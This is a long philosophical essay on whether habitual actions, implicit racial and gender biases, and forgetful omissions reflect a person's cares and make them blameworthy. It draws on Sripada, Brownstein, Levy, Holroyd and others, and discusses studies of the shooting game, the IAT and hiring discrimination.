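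Some habits may never have had much to do with the agent's cares. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on habitual action, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) describe what Kenneth Silver calls "habitual weakness". A man is late for an appointment and resolves to hurry, but he takes as long as usual in the shower. Sripada explains weakness of will by flaws in the self, such as laziness. But this man need not be lazy or especially fond of showers. If the person waiting for him is entitled to be annoyed, the reason may have to be something other than a care expressed by his long shower.

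### Habits as part of the person

One such reason is that he could have overridden the habit. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, gives the example of a British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais. Saying "It's a habit" does not free him from blame, because he can override a habit for a good reason, or even on a whim, whereas he can't do much about his heartbeat or his knee reflex. According to a definition that Douskos reports from Pollard's later work, a habitual action is one that a person has repeated in similar circumstances, that has become automatic through repetition, and over which she has "rational intervention control". She has this control if she could step in, even if she did not start the action by deciding to do it.

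Pollard later argued that habits also explain actions differently from desires and beliefs. A desire is supposed to explain an action by causing it. A habit, he thinks, explains an action as part of a pattern that stretches over time. He adds that a person's habits partly make her who she is. If so, Yuko's smile may be her own even after she has stopped caring about strangers, because her habit of smiling at people is part of who she is.

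This is plausible for some habits but much less so for others. Bermúdez and Felletti mention biting one's nails and always putting on the left sock first, which play little part in most people's idea of who they are. They also report an objection from the philosopher Lieke Asma about a woman who regularly goes to physiotherapy, where the therapist moves her arm up and down. The visits are her habit, the movement is part of them, and she could stop it at any moment. Pollard's view therefore seems to imply that the movement is her own action, when it is obviously the therapist's.

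Even if Pollard is right that a person's habits are her own, they may not show what she values. A lifelong nail-biter may think of the habit as typical of her and see nothing good in it. The driver at Calais is responsible for staying alert to which side of the road he is on, but driving on the left doesn't show that he prefers the left or that he is careless about French lives.

### Fluent action and knowing why

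Peter Railton, in a 2009 essay, took a more favourable view of automatic action. He thought people respond to reasons for action much as fluent speakers follow the rules of grammar, without thinking about them. An experienced driver changes gear smoothly, and a home cook prepares dinner without a recipe. As Bermúdez and Felletti explain, Railton holds that upbringing and practice train people to evaluate situations quickly and automatically. They may have no access to the evaluation, but they notice the feeling it produces. For example, someone about to tell a story stops because he senses that the subject is making his listeners uncomfortable.

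Railton thinks deliberation relies on such competence too. A woman choosing between two jobs has to notice that the commute matters and the colour of the office door does not, and to recognise when she has thought long enough. If she had to deliberate about each of these steps, she could never start. So it would be strange to count her final choice as her own but dismiss the fluent responses it depended on as mere mechanism.

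He counts an automatic response as done for a reason only if the process behind it responds to the relevant consideration as such and is "aptly expressive of one's identity or values". The storyteller passes this test if he stopped because his listeners were uncomfortable and would have carried on if they had been enjoying themselves. A filmgoer who eats as much stale popcorn as fresh is not responding to the taste in this way, whatever reason she gives for eating it.

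Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, object that Railton has not explained which processes are of the right kind. They use Donald Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not let go for that reason. Philosophers usually try to exclude such cases by requiring that the agent reason about what to do, or treat his desire as a reason. Railton can't easily use either requirement, because his fluent agents do neither. Sripada faces a similar difficulty. The climber's desire favours letting go, whereas Jimmy's care for his son does not favour taking an aspirin, so Sripada has to explain why unnerving someone is not a way of motivating him.

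Kalis and Ometto prefer an approach taken from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). An action is intentional if the agent can say what she is doing and why, without watching herself to find out. A woman reaching for an onion knows that she is going to chop it for a risotto, and that the risotto is for Christmas dinner. She knows this while she acts, even if she didn't think it through beforehand. The same can be true of a habit. A runner who goes out at nine every morning may reach for her shoes at nine even though she injured her knee yesterday. If someone asked, she could say that she was going for a run, so she is acting for a reason, even if it is not a good one today.

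Their approach treats habits differently when the agent doesn't notice them. They discuss a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation. If the soldiers did not know they were marching in formation, they did not do it for a reason. Likewise, if Yuko is unaware of smiling, she doesn't smile for a reason. This does not contradict Sripada, because an automatic act can express what someone cares about even if she doesn't do it for a reason and couldn't explain it. The film director's jealousy, for example, isn't something he does for a reason, but it still expresses what he cares about.

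People's own explanations are less useful than they seem for identifying the cares behind their habits. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose the best of several identical pairs of tights and justified their choice by its quality. Kalis and Ometto accept that these people were wrong about the tights and about what had influenced them, but hold that they still knew they were trying to pick the best pair. This is a fair defence of people's knowledge of their aims, but it does not extend to their cares. A runner may know that she is going for a run without knowing whether she does it for her health, for the solitude, or because it is nine o'clock.

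### Telling the truth out of habit

Sarah is at a party when a writer asks what she thought of a chapter in his book, which she has just read. She disliked it. Telling him so will hurt his feelings, won't improve the book, and may damage her career. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tactfully says that she had some reservations. Owens (2017) gives this example in *Habitual agency* and pairs it with that of Chris, who arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked. He isn't embarrassed about his body and sees no advantage in wearing his swimming trunks, but he keeps them on because he doesn't go naked in public.

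Chris and Sarah both choose what to do without weighing the reasons for and against. Owens thinks their choices make sense even if neither sees anything good in the particular act. He contrasts them with a man who eats sawdust because he craves it, expecting neither pleasure nor relief. Their acts are intelligible because they are habitual, whereas the sawdust eater has only his craving.

Owens compares habits with policies, which differ in how much they depend on their original motives. Someone who adopts a policy of running every day because it will add five years to her life has no reason to keep to it once she learns that running is more likely to give her a seizure. Continuing merely because it is her policy would make no sense. A habit of taking a daily walk, however, can grow out of several motives. A man might walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to take his mind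 off work, and on Wednesday to escape a family row. His motives might even conflict, if he walks one day to please his parents and another day to defy them. No single reason supports the habit, so it does not lose its point when one of them disappears.

Sarah may likewise have learned to tell the truth for reasons that don't apply at the party, such as wanting people to trust her or being too lazy to invent a lie. Owens thinks her answer still makes sense if she would stop letting the habit decide for her once she judged that truthfulness was not a virtue. He calls a trait a virtue if it is worth having for its own sake. She need not think about this at the time, or ever have thought about it. Her answer can therefore reflect what she values now, however the habit began. Unlike Sripada, who looks for a care that favours the action, Owens looks at the person's present attitude to the habit.

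This works well for truthfulness, which many people value even when it does no good. Wearing trunks is harder to see as a virtue, though Chris may think the custom of dressing in public is worth keeping. Owens also assumes that the judgment would make a difference. Many people still have a habit after deciding it is worthless, and the habit is then poor evidence of what they value. Owens allows that someone can intentionally smoke while regarding smoking as a bad habit, but only if she sees some good in it.

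Yuko never chose to smile at strangers, so the smile would probably not count as a habit in Owens's sense. Owens is interested in habits that people acquire by repeatedly choosing to do something, and he distinguishes them from automatic routines, such as exploring a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue. If he is right to separate the two, he has explained how deliberate habits can express values, but a theory like Sripada's would have to explain the least deliberate ones.

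Bermúdez and Felletti mention a habit that is difficult for all these views. A new police officer notices that her experienced colleagues treat white people differently from other people, and she starts to do the same without ever deciding to. Pollard can say that she is responsible because she could override the habit. Kalis and Ometto can say that she stops a driver for a reason if she knows why she is stopping him, but she may not know that she would have let a white driver go. Sripada has to find a care or a ranking that favours the difference in treatment, but the officer may only want to fit in with her colleagues. That would show something about her, but the driver's complaint is that she treats him as if he mattered less. This leaves open whether a bias like hers could itself be a care.

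## Biased shooting decisions and biased reading of job applications

A bias like the police officer's is hard to study on the road because no two drivers behave alike. Psychologists have therefore designed experiments that vary only a person's apparent race or sex.

In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues published experiments using a video game. Photographs of Black and white men appeared one at a time in city settings, and each man held either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. Participants pressed one button to shoot armed men and another to spare unarmed men, and in the first experiment they had 850 milliseconds to respond. They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, and lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. The participants, nearly all of them white students, were quicker to shoot an armed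 man if he was Black and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. When the researchers cut the time to 630 milliseconds, the bias appeared in people's mistakes.

Reading a job application takes much longer than deciding whether to shoot. In 2012 Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent 127 science professors at American universities an application from a student who wanted to manage a laboratory. The applications were identical except that the student was called John in some and Jennifer in others. On a seven-point scale, the professors rated John's competence at about 4.0 and Jennifer's at about 3.3. They suggested a starting salary of roughly $30,200 for him and $26,500 for her. Female professors favoured John as much as male professors did. But each professor read only one application, and one who gave Jennifer a low rating might have given John the same one, so we can't tell from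 the experiment which professors were biased.

Later results are less uniform. *Implicit attitudes and the ability argument* (Buckwalter 2018) describes a meta-analysis of 42 studies of the shooting game. Participants shot armed Black men faster and more often than armed white men, but they did not shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. In other studies, police officers also showed bias in their speed but not in mistaken shootings. This is an important limit on the evidence of bias, because mistaken shootings are the acts for which we would most want to blame someone.

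Later studies have not consistently found the preference for John either. In 2015 Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci found that science faculty preferred a woman to an equally qualified man for a junior professorship by about two to one. Nathan Honeycutt, Lee Jussim and colleagues have since repeated the laboratory-manager experiment with many more professors, and report a modest preference for the woman. Racial discrimination in hiring is better established. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and reported in 2022 that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points.

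### What an indirect test measures

These experiments compare how people treat different groups but do not show why they treat them that way. To find out why, psychologists test for implicit attitudes, which are likes, dislikes or associations that they measure indirectly. The best-known test is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Levy describes in *Am I A Racist?*. Participants use two computer keys to sort faces and words as fast as possible. At first, one key is for Black faces and unpleasant words such as "cancer", and the other is for white faces and pleasant words such as "puppy". Then the pairings change, so Black faces share a key with pleasant words. Most white Americans are faster with the first arrangement, and psychologists infer that these people associate Black people more readily with bad things.

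In another test, the affect misattribution procedure, participants see a Black or white face for about 75 milliseconds and then a Chinese character. White Americans typically find the character less attractive after a Black face than after a white one. Apparently they mistake a feeling about the face for a feeling about the character.

The name Jamal on a job application may bring the word "lazy" to a reader's mind whether or not she believes the stereotype, much as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. She may also be aware of the association. Buckwalter cites experiments in which people predicted their own scores on tests of such associations quite accurately. People may be worse at noticing how these associations affect their decisions. The reader may feel vaguely uneasy about Jamal's application, for example, and attribute this to his choice of degree.

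### How much the tests predict

People's scores on indirect tests are only moderately stable. In 2017 Bertram Gawronski and colleagues reported that scores taken a month or two apart correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.75 for questionnaires. If the scores are normally distributed, about 68% of people who score above average on an indirect test the first time will do so again. Scores on different indirect tests also correlate only weakly with one another.

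The scores predict little about what an individual will do. Buckwalter reports estimates of the correlation with behaviour ranging from 0.14 to 0.24, and some researchers put it near zero when they count only clearly discriminatory acts. With a correlation of 0.2, someone whose measured bias is above average has roughly a 56% chance of being above average in biased behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A later, more favourable analysis of 217 studies by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues found that indirect tests predicted behaviour about as well as questionnaires did, and that using both predicted it better than using either alone. But the behaviour they counted included physiological reactions, which people aren't blamed for.

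If an implicit attitude causes biased behaviour, changing the attitude should change the behaviour. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of procedures for changing scores on indirect tests, with 87,418 participants in total. One such procedure is to show people photographs of admired Black Americans. The procedures changed scores, though usually only slightly, and most of the studies lasted only a single session. The procedures had trivial effects on behaviour, and changes in the scores did not explain changes in behaviour. The changes in scores may also be short-lived. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine procedures on more than 6,000 people. All nine reduced measured bias immediately, but none had a lasting effect when the researchers retested people hours or days later.

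Implicit attitudes and discrimination may, then, have a common cause, with neither producing the other. Buckwalter thinks this is possible but warns against treating it as settled, since few of the studies measured behaviour. The changes may also have been too small and brief to affect what people did.

Kline and his colleagues measured discrimination without using the IAT, so doubts about the test are not a reason to doubt the discrimination they found. In 2022 Gawronski, Alison Ledgerwood and Paul Eastwick urged psychologists to distinguish bias on an indirect test from cases in which people are unaware that someone's race or sex affects how they treat that person. An employer may treat Jamal unfairly in this way whatever she scores on the IAT.

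### From a biased act to a care

The philosopher Michael Brownstein argued in 2016 that biased acts can show what a person cares about even if she rejects the bias. Like Sripada, he thinks that an act reflects on someone's character when it reflects what that person cares about, and that people can be wrong about what they care about. He mentions a stay-at-home father who wrote in the magazine *Slate* that he celebrated every advance women made but still objectified them in his imagination. We can't tell from the father's sincere opinions alone whether this habit of attention is part of him.

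Brownstein's account of caring is less demanding than Sripada's. He thinks something matters to a person if it reliably affects her feelings, motives and attention over time and in different situations, even if she doesn't judge it important.

For an act to reflect something a person cares about, that care must also cause the act in the right way. Brownstein imagines Jack, who volunteers at a soup kitchen because he cares about people in need. He meets Jill there and returns the next week only to impress her. His concern for people in need is one cause of the second visit, since he would never have met Jill without it, but the visit reflects his interest in Jill.

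To find out which care an act reflects, Brownstein looks for a pattern. If Jack stays away when Jill is not working, or starts going to horror films because she likes them, we can explain the visit by his interest in her. In another example, John complains that his partner Larry never listens to him. Larry's phone rings while he is replying, and he answers it. We usually learn little about someone when they answer a phone. But if Larry also wants to work at weekends and thinks about his job at dinner, answering it shows how much his work matters to him.

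Brownstein thinks the shooting game fits this pattern. Black faces produce a stronger early brain response associated with detecting threats, and the size of the difference predicts how biased a participant's shooting is. Telling oneself to think "safe" on seeing a Black face reduces bias in a related task, but telling oneself to think "accurate" does not, which suggests that fear is involved. People who associate Black men with violence on an indirect test also tend to show more bias in the game. Researchers have linked similar associations to what people pay attention to, how they interpret ambiguous faces, and whom they exclude. Brownstein concludes that the supposed violence of Black men matters to these participants, even though many of them would deny it.

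Brownstein treats biased hiring similarly. The professors who rated Jennifer less competent also offered her a lower salary and less mentoring. He takes this as evidence that the supposed intellectual superiority of men matters to them.

It is odd to call this a care, though. On Sripada's account, people would be sorry to lose a care, but most participants would presumably be glad if a pill could rid them of the association between Black men and violence. It is more natural to say that they care about not being shot, which is harmless, and that their fault is a distorted sense of who is dangerous. Brownstein can reply that the label doesn't matter provided the bias lasts and affects enough of a person's life, but this reply depends on evidence that it does both.

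### Whose pattern is it?

We can draw conclusions about Jack because he went to both the soup kitchen and the horror films. But most of the evidence on bias comes from different experiments with different people. One group shot too quickly, another looked longer at Black faces, and a third excluded someone, so it doesn't follow that any one person did all three. The weak correlations between tests and behaviour suggest that many people who show a bias in one experiment would show little in another.

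Correll's results raise a problem for Brownstein's view. Participants who saw a stronger association between Black men and violence in the wider culture showed more bias in the game, but those with more personal prejudice did not. Black and white members of a community sample showed about the same amount of bias. These results would be surprising if the bias reflected each person's own attitude to Black men. They are easier to explain if the players had all learned the same stereotype, whether or not they agreed with it.

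Brownstein also cites an experiment in which people showed more bias in the game after reading a newspaper story about a Black criminal than after reading one about a white criminal. He takes this as evidence that the association between Black men and violence causes the biased shooting. That may well be right, but if one newspaper story can change the bias so much, the bias looks less like a lasting part of the person. Levy adds that a bias people have unlearned in one setting can return in another that differs only slightly. He thinks a tendency to react in one way in one specific situation is too narrow to be a character trait.

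Brownstein accepts that psychologists need to follow the same people for longer and observe them in more situations. A single test is a poor guide to any trait, just as one late arrival tells us little about how punctual someone is. In *Implicitness and the Self*, Brownstein imagines a man at a conference who addresses the male speakers as "Professor" and the women by their first names. He is appalled when a friend points this out. If this is all he does, he may just have picked it up from the people around him. If he also interrupts women, forgets what they said and is surprised when they are right, his colleagues have the kind of evidence Brownstein needs. They can collect it without an IAT, so the test's low reliability does not weaken their case.

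### One attitude against all the others

Suppose the man at the conference does have such a lasting bias, but has also spent years campaigning for equal pay. Levy objected in 2011 that attributionists ought to excuse him, because they blame someone only when his act reflects his values. One attitude that conflicts with nearly everything else he values does not do this, and Levy says it makes no sense to ask him to justify a bias he has spent years opposing.

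Brownstein answers that this assumes people have a single, consistent stance. He borrows Sripada's view of the deep self as a mosaic whose pieces may not fit together. It is irrational to hold two beliefs you know to be incompatible. But a woman can rationally care about both her career and being at home with her children, even though she knows she can't fully have both. The man at the conference may likewise care about equality and still be disposed to take men more seriously.

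This is a good reply to the claim that an attitude can't belong to someone if it conflicts with his values. It doesn't show that every such attitude is his own, because the unwilling addict's craving also conflicts with what he values. To tell whether the bias belongs to the man, we still need the evidence from his feelings, attention and behaviour. Even if that evidence shows that it does, his opposition to the bias counts in his favour on Arpaly and Schroeder's whole-self theory, and he is less blameworthy than someone who was content with it.

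The philosopher Shannon Spaulding raised a related difficulty for Brownstein. She argued that it is hard to tell which cares are central, because how people resolve conflicts between their cares varies a great deal with the situation. Brownstein replied that we may not need to know. In his view, showing that an act reflects a care makes moral appraisal appropriate in principle. How we should respond depends on other things, such as our relationship to the person and whether he ought to have known about his bias.

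The IAT shows that Levy himself has a moderate racial bias. In *Am I A Racist?*, he considers theories that define racism by beliefs, feelings or behaviour, and concludes that it would be very misleading to call him a racist. But he accepts that he deserves some of the disapproval that the word carries. This seems reasonable, because the attitude is real but narrow.

### Is the fear only a reflex?

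Brownstein's account relies on a connection between cares and emotions, but the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks only some emotions are connected to cares. She distinguishes primary emotions, such as disgust, rage and the fear that makes a driver brake when the car in front stops, from secondary emotions, such as grief, gratitude and jealousy. A mouse that crouches when a hawk's shadow passes can feel a primary emotion without understanding its situation. Someone who is grieving thinks about the person she has lost and imagines how things might have gone. Jaworska holds that only secondary emotions, which involve self-awareness and thought about what one's feelings mean, can help make up a person's identity over time. If she is right, a flash of fear in the shooting game does not reflect a care.

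Brownstein replies that if an emotion must involve awareness and deliberation before it can reflect on someone, then the deliberation seems to be what makes it reflect on them, and his theory loses its advantage over those that require choice. He also thinks many emotions fall between Jaworska's two kinds. For example, a student may be afraid of tomorrow's chemistry test without noticing her fear, even though she knows that she is well prepared and that the test is minor. Her fear depends on her understanding that there is a test and on her valuing good marks, so it is not a reflex.

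The chemistry student is a convincing example, but the shooting game may not resemble it. Her fear concerns something she wants, so it would disappear if the teacher cancelled the test. A player's fear of Black faces depends on a learned stereotype, unlike the mouse's fear of hawks, but people can learn phobias too. The plan to think "safe" doesn't settle the matter, because repeating a word might suppress a reaction without changing what the person takes to be dangerous. It would be more revealing to know whether the player's fear falls when he has good evidence that the men in a particular neighbourhood are harmless.

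Hiring raises a different problem, because the professors may not have felt much. Brownstein points out that even stereotypes that seem unemotional come with feelings, and that people often make up for a low opinion of a group's ability by feeling warmly towards it. The professors in Moss-Racusin's study said they liked Jennifer more than John, which shows that someone can treat a woman unfairly without disliking her.

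### Patchy endorsements

If biases are not emotions, they may be hidden beliefs. Smith, who thinks that people can hold judgments they would sincerely deny, could then say that the professors judged women less competent. But Levy argues in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* that implicit attitudes are "patchy endorsements" rather than beliefs or mere associations. He thinks they represent the world as being a certain way, but support only some of the inferences that beliefs do and respond to only some kinds of evidence.

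Some experiments suggest that implicit biases are more than associations. People will pay extra for a sweater that a celebrity has worn, but less if it has been washed since. People like clean laundry, so washing should raise the price if they were only responding to pleasant associations. They seem to reason, without noticing, that washing removes whatever the celebrity left behind.

Other experiments suggest that implicit attitudes fall short of being beliefs. People preferred a drink made with sugar from a jar labelled as table sugar to one made with sugar from a jar labelled "not poison". They presumably understood the second label, but the "not" had no effect on some part of their thinking. In another study, participants learned that one invented group behaved well and another badly, and then that the experimenters had mixed the groups up. Their stated opinions reversed at once, but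 their implicit attitudes stayed the same.

In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that a person can control what she does without being aware of how. A great tennis player adjusts to the surface, the weather and her opponent, and a witty speaker adjusts to the mood of a conversation. Both respond systematically to reasons. But a man might choose a less qualified man over a better qualified woman because of an implicit attitude. His choice is sexist because he failed to respond to her qualifications. Levy argues that if this insensitivity explains why the choice was sexist, the man did not have enough control over its being sexist to be responsible for that.

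This conclusion does not depend on fine distinctions between kinds of mental state, such as the one between beliefs and patchy endorsements. That distinction is not sharp, since many ordinary beliefs, such as a parent's belief that his son is a gifted musician, respond badly to evidence.

A more serious worry is that the argument excuses too much. A man who openly believes that women are incompetent is also insensitive to the woman's qualifications, and this too explains why his choice is sexist. Levy could answer that the open sexist has a belief he could reconsider, but then much depends on which process we examine in the implicitly biased man. His association may respond to very little. His whole procedure for choosing, which includes reading two applications, comparing them and perhaps talking to a colleague, responds to a great deal, and would probably have led him to appoint the woman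 if her advantage had been large enough. As with the driver's steering, either description is possible. For slow decisions, at least, the wider description seems more natural, because the man is answerable for how he went about choosing.

### Controlling a bias indirectly

Holroyd, in *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, distinguishes having a bias, being influenced by it, and failing to respond once one knows about it. Nobody can get rid of a bias just by deciding to. People can suppress one for a while, but it may come back more strongly when they stop trying. Holroyd denies that responsibility requires such direct control. People can't play the piano or speak Spanish just by deciding to either, but they can take steps to learn. They can also take steps against bias, such as seeking out examples that contradict a stereotype or planning in advance how to respond in a given situation.

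Holroyd also argues that people have some control over biases they don't know about. In one set of studies, people who thought avoiding prejudice was important in itself showed less bias on indirect tests than those who worried about what others would think. The difference remained even when a demanding second task made deliberate control difficult. In other studies, people who valued fairness showed less bias after thinking about a time they had fallen short than after thinking about a success. Holroyd suggests that feeling satisfied with one's record switches off the goal of being fair.

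Holroyd compares two women. One is consciously prejudiced against Black people and tries to hide it, but she blinks more and makes less eye contact when she talks to them. The other thinks people should avoid prejudice because it causes tension, and is confident that she is fair, but she behaves the same way without knowing it. Holroyd thinks both can be blamed, because their reactions depend on attitudes they could have changed.

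The second woman's case is weaker than the first's. Her complacency is a fault, and we could criticise it if we knew about it. But the evidence on whether it causes her blinking comes from a kind of test that predicts individual behaviour badly. She might have cared deeply about fairness and blinked just as much. She probably couldn't have done much about the bias itself either, because the effects of most procedures for reducing it fade quickly. She could more easily have changed how she makes decisions, for example by having someone remove the names from applications before she reads them.

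Buckwalter gives more weight to this difference between controlling an attitude and controlling what one does. He disputes each premise of what he calls the ability argument. The premises are that someone can't control an implicit attitude, that the attitude causes her to act, and that she is responsible for the act only if she can control it. The conclusion is that she isn't responsible. He argues that implicit attitudes can change, that the evidence that they cause much behaviour is weak, and that people may be responsible for things they can't do. In one experiment, participants read about a man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema but deliberately waits at home until it is too late. They agreed both that he could no longer get there on time and that he still ought to.

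The cinema case won't persuade many defenders of the control condition, because the man made himself late. Buckwalter's reply to the second step, if it is right, also defeats Brownstein's argument along with the ability argument. If implicit attitudes do not cause discrimination, they are no excuse for it, but the discrimination can't express them either.

His best point is that the conclusion would not follow even if every step were true, because an attitude that someone can't control may still lead to behaviour that she can. A man who can't help disliking his sister's husband can still be polite to him at dinner. An employer with a whole afternoon to read job applications can likewise control how she judges them, but this is much less obviously true of a player with 630 milliseconds to decide whether to shoot.

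### What the committee should have known

Even an employer who could take precautions has no reason to if she doesn't know she needs them. In *Who's Responsible for This?*, Washington and Kelly imagine a hiring committee with three members from different times. One is an open racist. The second sincerely believes in equality but comes from 1980, before psychologists did the research on implicit bias. The third has the same beliefs and biases as the second but comes from 2014, and is vaguely aware of the research but hasn't looked into it. The committee invites only candidates with white-sounding names to interview, although others are equally qualified.

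Washington and Kelly think the member from 2014 deserves considerably more blame than the one from 1980. They compare him to a student who misses an exam because he didn't check the syllabus, and to a doctor whose patient dies because she hasn't kept up with new treatments. All three were ignorant, but in their roles they ought to have known better. On this view, how much someone is to blame can depend on what other people have discovered.

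The two egalitarians have the same attitudes, so the difference in blame can't come from what their biases reveal about them. It may come partly from what the later member's ignorance reveals. He had heard that people like him might be treating applicants unfairly and did not find out more. As with the forgotten birthday, this is some evidence of how much the matter means to him, though he may only have been busy. The member from 1980 may not be wholly innocent either. *Responsibility for implicit bias* (Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford 2017) notes that people who suffered discrimination had been describing it long before psychologists tested for it. Someone who listened to them, or noticed that her committee kept choosing white candidates, could have suspected a problem without reading any research.

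What a responsible member ought to know has also changed since 2014. She should now know that her IAT score will tell her little about how she will read an application, and that a brief training session probably won't change how she reads one. Hiding the names is a more sensible precaution, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

### Alienation and the duty to put things right

Glasgow, in *What are we responsible for?*, concentrates on people whose biases are alien to them on any theory of the deep self. He agrees with Frankfurt that the unwilling addict's alienation from his craving at least partly excuses him. But many people who discover a bias they hate don't feel excused. And when someone is unfaithful, or says something hurtful that he doesn't mean, we don't usually excuse him on the grounds that the motive was alien to him. Glasgow proposes that the conditions for responsibility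 vary with the harm. On his view, alienation excuses the addict but doesn't excuse discrimination, because taking the drug is less harmful.

The addict probably seems blameless for the simpler reason that we imagine he can't stop, whereas the unfaithful husband could have gone home. To test this, suppose the addict neglects a child while intoxicated. If he could not have avoided taking the drug or found someone else to look after the child, many people would hesitate to blame him despite the harm. A biased person who had taken every reasonable precaution might deserve as much sympathy as the addict.

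People may have duties to those they harm even if they are not to blame. Holroyd and colleagues describe a professor who believes in equality but marks Black students' work slightly lower than equally good work by white students, and is a little less patient with them. They report that the philosopher Robin Zheng separates two questions about the professor. One is whether her conduct reflects on her in a way that warrants praise or blame, which Zheng calls "attributability". The other is whether she must help to repair the damage, which Zheng calls "accountability", although most writers use that word for blame and sanctions. In Zheng's sense, the professor can be accountable even if the bias is not attributable to her, because people should help to repair damage they cause even when it isn't their fault.

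This is plausible about the marks, since a student who lost a scholarship because of them has a claim to have them corrected, whatever the professor's values are. An apology is less straightforward because it usually admits a fault, and the student may reasonably want to know whether there was one.

Zheng and others also worry that blaming people for their biases makes them defensive. The evidence is mixed. Holroyd and her colleagues mention a study of their own in which blaming people for racial bias did not increase the bias and made them more determined to do something about it. Participants still reported this stronger motivation six months later. The researchers suggest that blame is less threatening when it reminds someone of a standard she already accepts.

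### How lay people judge biased acts

Some philosophers claim that people ordinarily excuse unconscious bias. In 2010 Daryl Cameron, Keith Payne and Joshua Knobe tested this in two experiments, each with 92 American psychology students. The students read about someone who sincerely believes in equality, such as John, a manager who sometimes unfairly denies promotions to African Americans. In one version, John has a "sub-conscious dislike" of African Americans that he doesn't know about. In another, he knows he has a gut feeling of dislike and rejects it, but has difficulty controlling its influence. In the third, the students learn only that John claims to believe in equality but discriminates. They then rated how morally responsible he was and whether he deserved blame or punishment.

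Participants held John less responsible when he was unaware of his dislike. When he knew about it but struggled to control it, they held him about as responsible as when the story gave no explanation. In the second experiment, students who read about the unconscious dislike were also less angry with John and thought he had less control. But they were not significantly less likely to think his behaviour showed who he really was.

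This last result fits only loosely with the distinction between what an act reveals and what others may do about it. In the researchers' analysis of how the answers were related, the students seemed to adjust their view of John's true self to match their view of his responsibility, rather than the reverse. Brownstein also points out that the questions did not separate responsibility, blame, punishment and accountability. No question was simply about whether John was unfair or prejudiced.

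We learn even less from the experiments about biases that are beyond control. In the story, John found his gut feeling hard to control, but not impossible, and the students seem to have thought that he could have tried harder. That is a natural thing to think about a man deciding on promotions, because he has time to ask a colleague to check his decisions. The students might judge a player in the shooting game differently, even if he knew all about his bias, because knowing about it would not give him more time.

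## A forgotten errand and mistakes without ill will

In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas (2020) discuss a case they call "Bourbon". Randy is about to leave home for his university department when Al rings to say they are out of bourbon. Randy's usual route goes past a liquor store, so he promises to buy a bottle. On the way he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and he doesn't remember the bourbon until he reaches the department.

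Most people would say that Randy owes Al an apology. If he thought little of Al, we could explain this as we would for the friend who forgets a birthday because she doesn't care enough. But suppose Randy is fond of Al, takes promises seriously and wanted to keep this one. Then his lapse reveals no bad attitude, and it is hard to find anything else to blame him for, since he didn't decide to skip the store and never noticed that he was breaking his word. Murray and Vargas call this an unwitting omission, an unintended failure to act by someone who is unaware throughout that he is failing or will fail.

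People can forget even the people they love most. Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility for Forgetting*, report that since 1998 an average of 37 children a year have died of heatstroke in the United States because their parents forgot them in hot cars. Typically the parent had broken from their routine that day and was hurrying to work. Few people would conclude that these parents did not love their children.

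### Blame without a bad attitude

If blame is a response to ill will or indifference, Randy does not deserve blame. Matthew Talbert, who defends a quality-of-will theory, accepts this conclusion. He thinks an unwitting omission is blameworthy only if it expresses an objectionable attitude, and he suspects that we blame people like Randy because we are too quick to assume that a lapse expresses one.

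Sripada reached a similar verdict in 2015 about a woman he calls Mrs Smith, who always rings her grandson Billy on his birthday. This year, someone mentions the date while she is playing cards, but it doesn't remind her of his birthday. She doesn't ring, and Billy is sad. Sripada says that Mrs Smith can express herself in a wide range of situations, but that this ability fails on this occasion. He thinks she isn't responsible for the omission because it doesn't express her self.

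Talbert's suspicion is plausible about Al, who can't know for certain what Randy cares about and may wonder whether the promise meant anything to him. It is less plausible about Randy, who knows that he cared and still feels he should apologise. Talbert could reply, as Levy did about the forgotten birthday, that a person can apologise without admitting responsibility. That reply is reasonable when so little is at stake, but it is harder to accept when a parent forgets a child. The other parent might never doubt that the forgetful parent loves the child and still be unable to forgive the lapse, and it would be odd to call this a mistake about the forgetful parent's attitudes.

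### Looking for an earlier choice

Volitionists would look for something Randy chose before he forgot. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen defend a strict version of this view, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out their argument. Someone is to blame for a wrong act only if he consciously believed it was wrong, or if he acted from ignorance he is to blame for. People can't directly choose what to be ignorant of, so he can be to blame for his ignorance only through some earlier act or omission that caused it. But the same condition applies to the earlier act. If he didn't realise that it was wrong either, we have to keep looking further back until we find something he did while consciously thinking that he shouldn't. Rosen writes that our first sin must be "a knowing sin", in a passage quoted in Hartford's *Complex Akrasia and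 Blameworthiness*.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient the wrong type of blood because she skipped the usual chart check to get to her golf club on time. If she knew that she ought to check, volitionists can trace her blame to the moment she skipped it. Similarly, Randy might have thought as he left the house that he ought to set a reminder, and not bothered. But he may have had no such thought, and no reason to expect that he would forget a store he was about to pass. In that case the strict volitionist has to say that he is not to blame.

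Zimmerman and Levy think that people seldom knowingly neglect a precaution against ignorance, so this view would excuse much more than Randy's lapse. Rosen adds that we can rarely be sure someone knowingly did wrong. Someone who first thinks he should set a reminder may persuade himself that he needn't, and an observer will find it hard to tell him apart from someone who doesn't set one but still thinks he should.

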